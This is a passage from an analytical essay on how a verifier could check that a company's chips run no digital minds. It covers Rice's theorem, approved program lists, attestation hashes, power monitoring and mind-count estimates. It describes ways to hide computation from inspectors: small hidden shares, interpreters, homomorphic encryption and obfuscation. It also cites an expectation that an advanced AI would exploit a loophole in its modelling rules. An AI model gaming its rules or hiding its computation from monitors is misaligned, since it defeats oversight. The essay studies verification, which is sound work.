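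### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, suggests that it may be impossible to replace a list with software that reads any program and reports whether it contains a mind. The theorem concerns nontrivial properties of computable functions, which Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* defines as properties that at least one such function has and at least one lacks. For every nontrivial property, no general procedure can take any program and determine whether the function it computes has that property.

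The proof rests on the halting problem. Suppose a test could tell whether any given program doubles the number it receives. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q to the end, ignores the result and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input if Q finishes and produces nothing if Q runs forever, so the test would reveal whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The same kind of argument works for every other nontrivial property.

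Rice's theorem does not by itself prove that perfectly separating people from nonpeople is impossible, although the LessWrong wiki calls this a trivial consequence of the theorem. The theorem is about which output a program gives for each input, whereas experience may depend on how the program produces that output. A brain simulation and an enormous table of prepared answers could in principle compute the same function, and many people would say that only the simulation might have experiences. Hertel also finds that Rice's theorem does not settle the question. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, reaches a similar conclusion about the traits of intelligent machines in general.

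Hertel assumes that consciousness results from computation, and that some computations are conscious while others are not. From this he argues that any program able to detect consciousness in every other program must itself be conscious. A time-limited version of the detection problem can be solved, but not if the detector has even slightly less time. If Hertel is right, using a universal detector to enforce a ban on conscious programs would violate the ban.

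A verifier can still use a list of programs. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people can prove things about particular programs, and a list contains only a limited number of them. The verifier can check whether a program is on the list by comparing hashes, without analyzing what the program does.

For programs that are not on the list, Arbital notes that the best general way to learn about a program's output is to run it. That is acceptable when looking for ordinary bugs, but in this case running the program might create the mind that the rule forbids.

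A careless entry could still undermine the list. Arbital points out that nobody can safely approve a whole class of programs that is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right input. For example, in a simulation of gravity in a solar system, an enormous arrangement of bodies could in principle act as a computer that simulates a person. Nobody is likely to hide minds this way, because it would be extremely slow. But an interpreter, the program that runs code written in a language such as Python, poses the same problem in practice, because its hash stays the same whatever code it runs. Entries for flexible programs therefore have to limit the input too, for example to approved code or model weights.

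### An undeclared brain emulation

Suppose the company runs a brain emulation on 300 of the chips it says are answering prompts. A verifier looking for the signature of a mind would have nothing to compare the readings with.

With a list of declared programs, the verifier has several chances to notice an undeclared one without having to identify it. An accurate attestation report would show an unfamiliar hash, the company would have to explain any snapshot of the chips' memory, and the chips would probably draw a different current than they do during ordinary inference.

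One of Kimpson's experiments came fairly close to this situation. Training ran as a second process on the same chip as the declared inference, using the capacity that inference left spare. The monitor flagged every window of training, but the target for training in these runs was at least a quarter of the chip's time. An operator could use only 1% of the time on every chip, and nobody has tested whether the monitor would flag that. Minds run this way would be slow, but the operator might not care.

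The list helps more in this case than in the other three. The operator would have to forge the evidence, closely imitate an approved program, or move the emulation to uncounted chips.

### Minds inside a scientific simulation

Now suppose the company declares everything it runs, including a detailed simulation of how a city's residents would behave in an epidemic. *Mindcrime* explains that better predictions require more detailed models, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, even if not the one it models. A program that tested thousands of versions of a resident might then create thousands of people and delete them when it finished.

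All the technical checks would support the company's declaration. The program would have the right hash, and a second run would give the same forecasts, though it would also create the minds again. The power readings would match the reference recordings because the minds would have been running when the inspectors made those recordings.

Reviewers would have to catch the problem before approving the program. That should be easy for an ordinary weather model, which calculates the movement of air and water and contains nothing that resembles a person. An epidemic model that treats each resident as a few numbers, such as age and daily contacts, should not be difficult either. Simulations for brain research are much harder to judge, because their scientific value may depend on the same detail that makes them worrying.

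Arbital suggests that AI systems avoid detailed models of humans and other minds altogether. Reviewers could similarly reject programs that simulate people or brains beyond a certain level of detail. This would block some useful neuroscience, and it might not be enough. Arbital expects that an advanced AI system looking for the most accurate model of a person that the rules allow would find a loophole that encodes a mind in a way nobody foresaw.

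### Minds inside declared inference

In the third case, the company runs only an approved language model. Every hash is correct, and every answer the verifier samples matches a second run. If the model has experiences while it writes, these checks confirm only that it ran as declared. Looking for a signature in the readings would not help, since they would show ordinary inference.

The company might run minds without knowing it. Caviola and Saad's experts disagreed about whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, though Caviola and Saad caution that the sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Arbital adds that only part of a system might be a mind. For example, a component that manages memory might be complex enough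 to be conscious, and a review of the whole system could miss it.

It is also unclear how many minds one model would amount to. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question of experience by counting AI systems with observable traits that make them natural candidates for moral consideration:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in a complex environment
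- the ability to learn and develop
- general intelligence or creativity

A system need not have all five. Shiller expects most such systems to run on servers and, in his median case, the most numerous to be consumer products such as virtual friends and personal secretaries. One model on one group of chips might talk to customers as a hundred virtual friends. Shiller would count a hundred systems, because he counts the relationships that users see, but someone else might count one model or thousands of separate conversations. A verifier could learn from its records how many answers the model produced, but not which count is right.

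A list could still help if it covered models as well as programs. The verifier could remove from it any model that showed too many of Saad's markers, and the technical checks would then confirm that the company had stopped using that model. But if reviewers wrongly approved a model, accurate monitoring would not correct the mistake.

### Minds inside encrypted computation

Encryption affects the two strategies differently depending on where the chip decrypts the data. Inside a trusted execution environment, the chip works on decrypted data and outsiders can still verify the code, so an approved list can still work as long as the attested software also checks any model it loads against the list.

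Fully homomorphic encryption hides more, because the chip calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it and produces an encrypted result. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* considers what it would mean for a mind to exist inside such a computation. Someone who recorded every number on the chip would see what looked like random data. Usually, an observer can still see which operations the chip performs, but the owner could hide those too by encrypting the program and running it on a general interpreter.

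A related technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can read how it works. *Secure homes for digital people* proposes using it to protect simulated people from whoever owns the hardware. The person would live inside an obfuscated "home", a program that controls what they perceive. It would keep the owner from reading or altering their mind, and would keep out an inspector in the same way.

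At present it would be far too slow. The post puts the slowdown at around a factor of 10^10. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind needs 10^15 operations a second to run in real time, and that the company's 10,000 chips can do 10^15 each. The whole data center would then need more than 11 days to simulate one second of one mind. According to the post, it would not be surprising if better methods eventually reduced the slowdown to a factor of two, but 10 or 10,000 is also plausible. At a factor of 10,000, the data center could run one hidden mind in real time, and at two it could run 5,000.

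A classifier might learn to recognize encrypted computing, since it uses unusual arithmetic, but it could not identify the program being run. The simplest solution is to leave general interpreters for encrypted programs off the list. The company then couldn't use them even for legitimate purposes, unless it agreed to decrypt samples in a secure auditing environment. The restriction could also hurt the minds it is meant to protect. If a government permitted a few simulated minds, as Saad thinks it might have to, those minds could have good reason to want to run in encrypted form, so that nobody else could access them.

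### How many minds could fit in a hidden share

Whether the remaining gaps matter depends on how many minds they could hold. If a facility can do F operations a second, the operator hides a share s of them, and one mind needs m operations a second in real time, the number of hidden minds is

N = s × F / m

The company's 10,000 chips give F = 10^19. m is an assumption, and the table uses two values that differ by a factor of 1,000. The results are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

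| Hidden share | Hidden operations a second | Minds at 10^15 operations a second each | Minds at 10^18 operations a second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^17 | 100 | One, at a tenth of real time |
| 5.9% | 5.9 × 10^17 | 590 | One, at about 60% of real time |
| 41% | 4.1 × 10^18 | 4,100 | About 4 |

The 5.9% and 41% shares are Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter figures for single chips. Applying them to the whole facility illustrates what gaps of that size would mean, but doesn't establish what a verifier could guarantee there. Without the assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's overhead, the 5.9% share rises to 34%, enough for 3,400 minds at the lower value of m.

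Counting minds in real time can understate how much time they live through at the higher value. A mind that runs at a tenth of normal speed still lives through three days in a 30-day month. At the lower value, the 100 minds in the first row would together live through about eight years in the same month, and the 4,100 in the last row about 337 years.

The answer depends mostly on how many minds count as a large population. Suppose a treaty set the limit at 1,000 minds per facility. With m = 10^15, the verifier would have to keep the hidden share below 10%, so a gap of 5.9% would be acceptable but one of 41% would not. With m = 10^18, the entire data center could run only ten minds, so the company could not exceed the limit there even without checks.

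Shiller's forecasts suggest a much higher standard. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his range spans several orders of magnitude. Compared with 100 million, even 4,100 hidden minds would be very few. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, could together run about 20 million minds at the lower value of m and 20,000 at the higher one. These figures do not apply directly to virtual friends, since one group of chips can serve many of them.

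A government might also care about much smaller numbers of simulated minds. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* argues that people could design digital minds to suffer far more intensely than any animal can, in which case a hundred of them might matter more than a large population with ordinary lives. If the rule forbade even one such mind, and a mind needed 10^15 operations a second, a single chip could run it. The verifier would then have to account for more than 99.99% of the company's computing.
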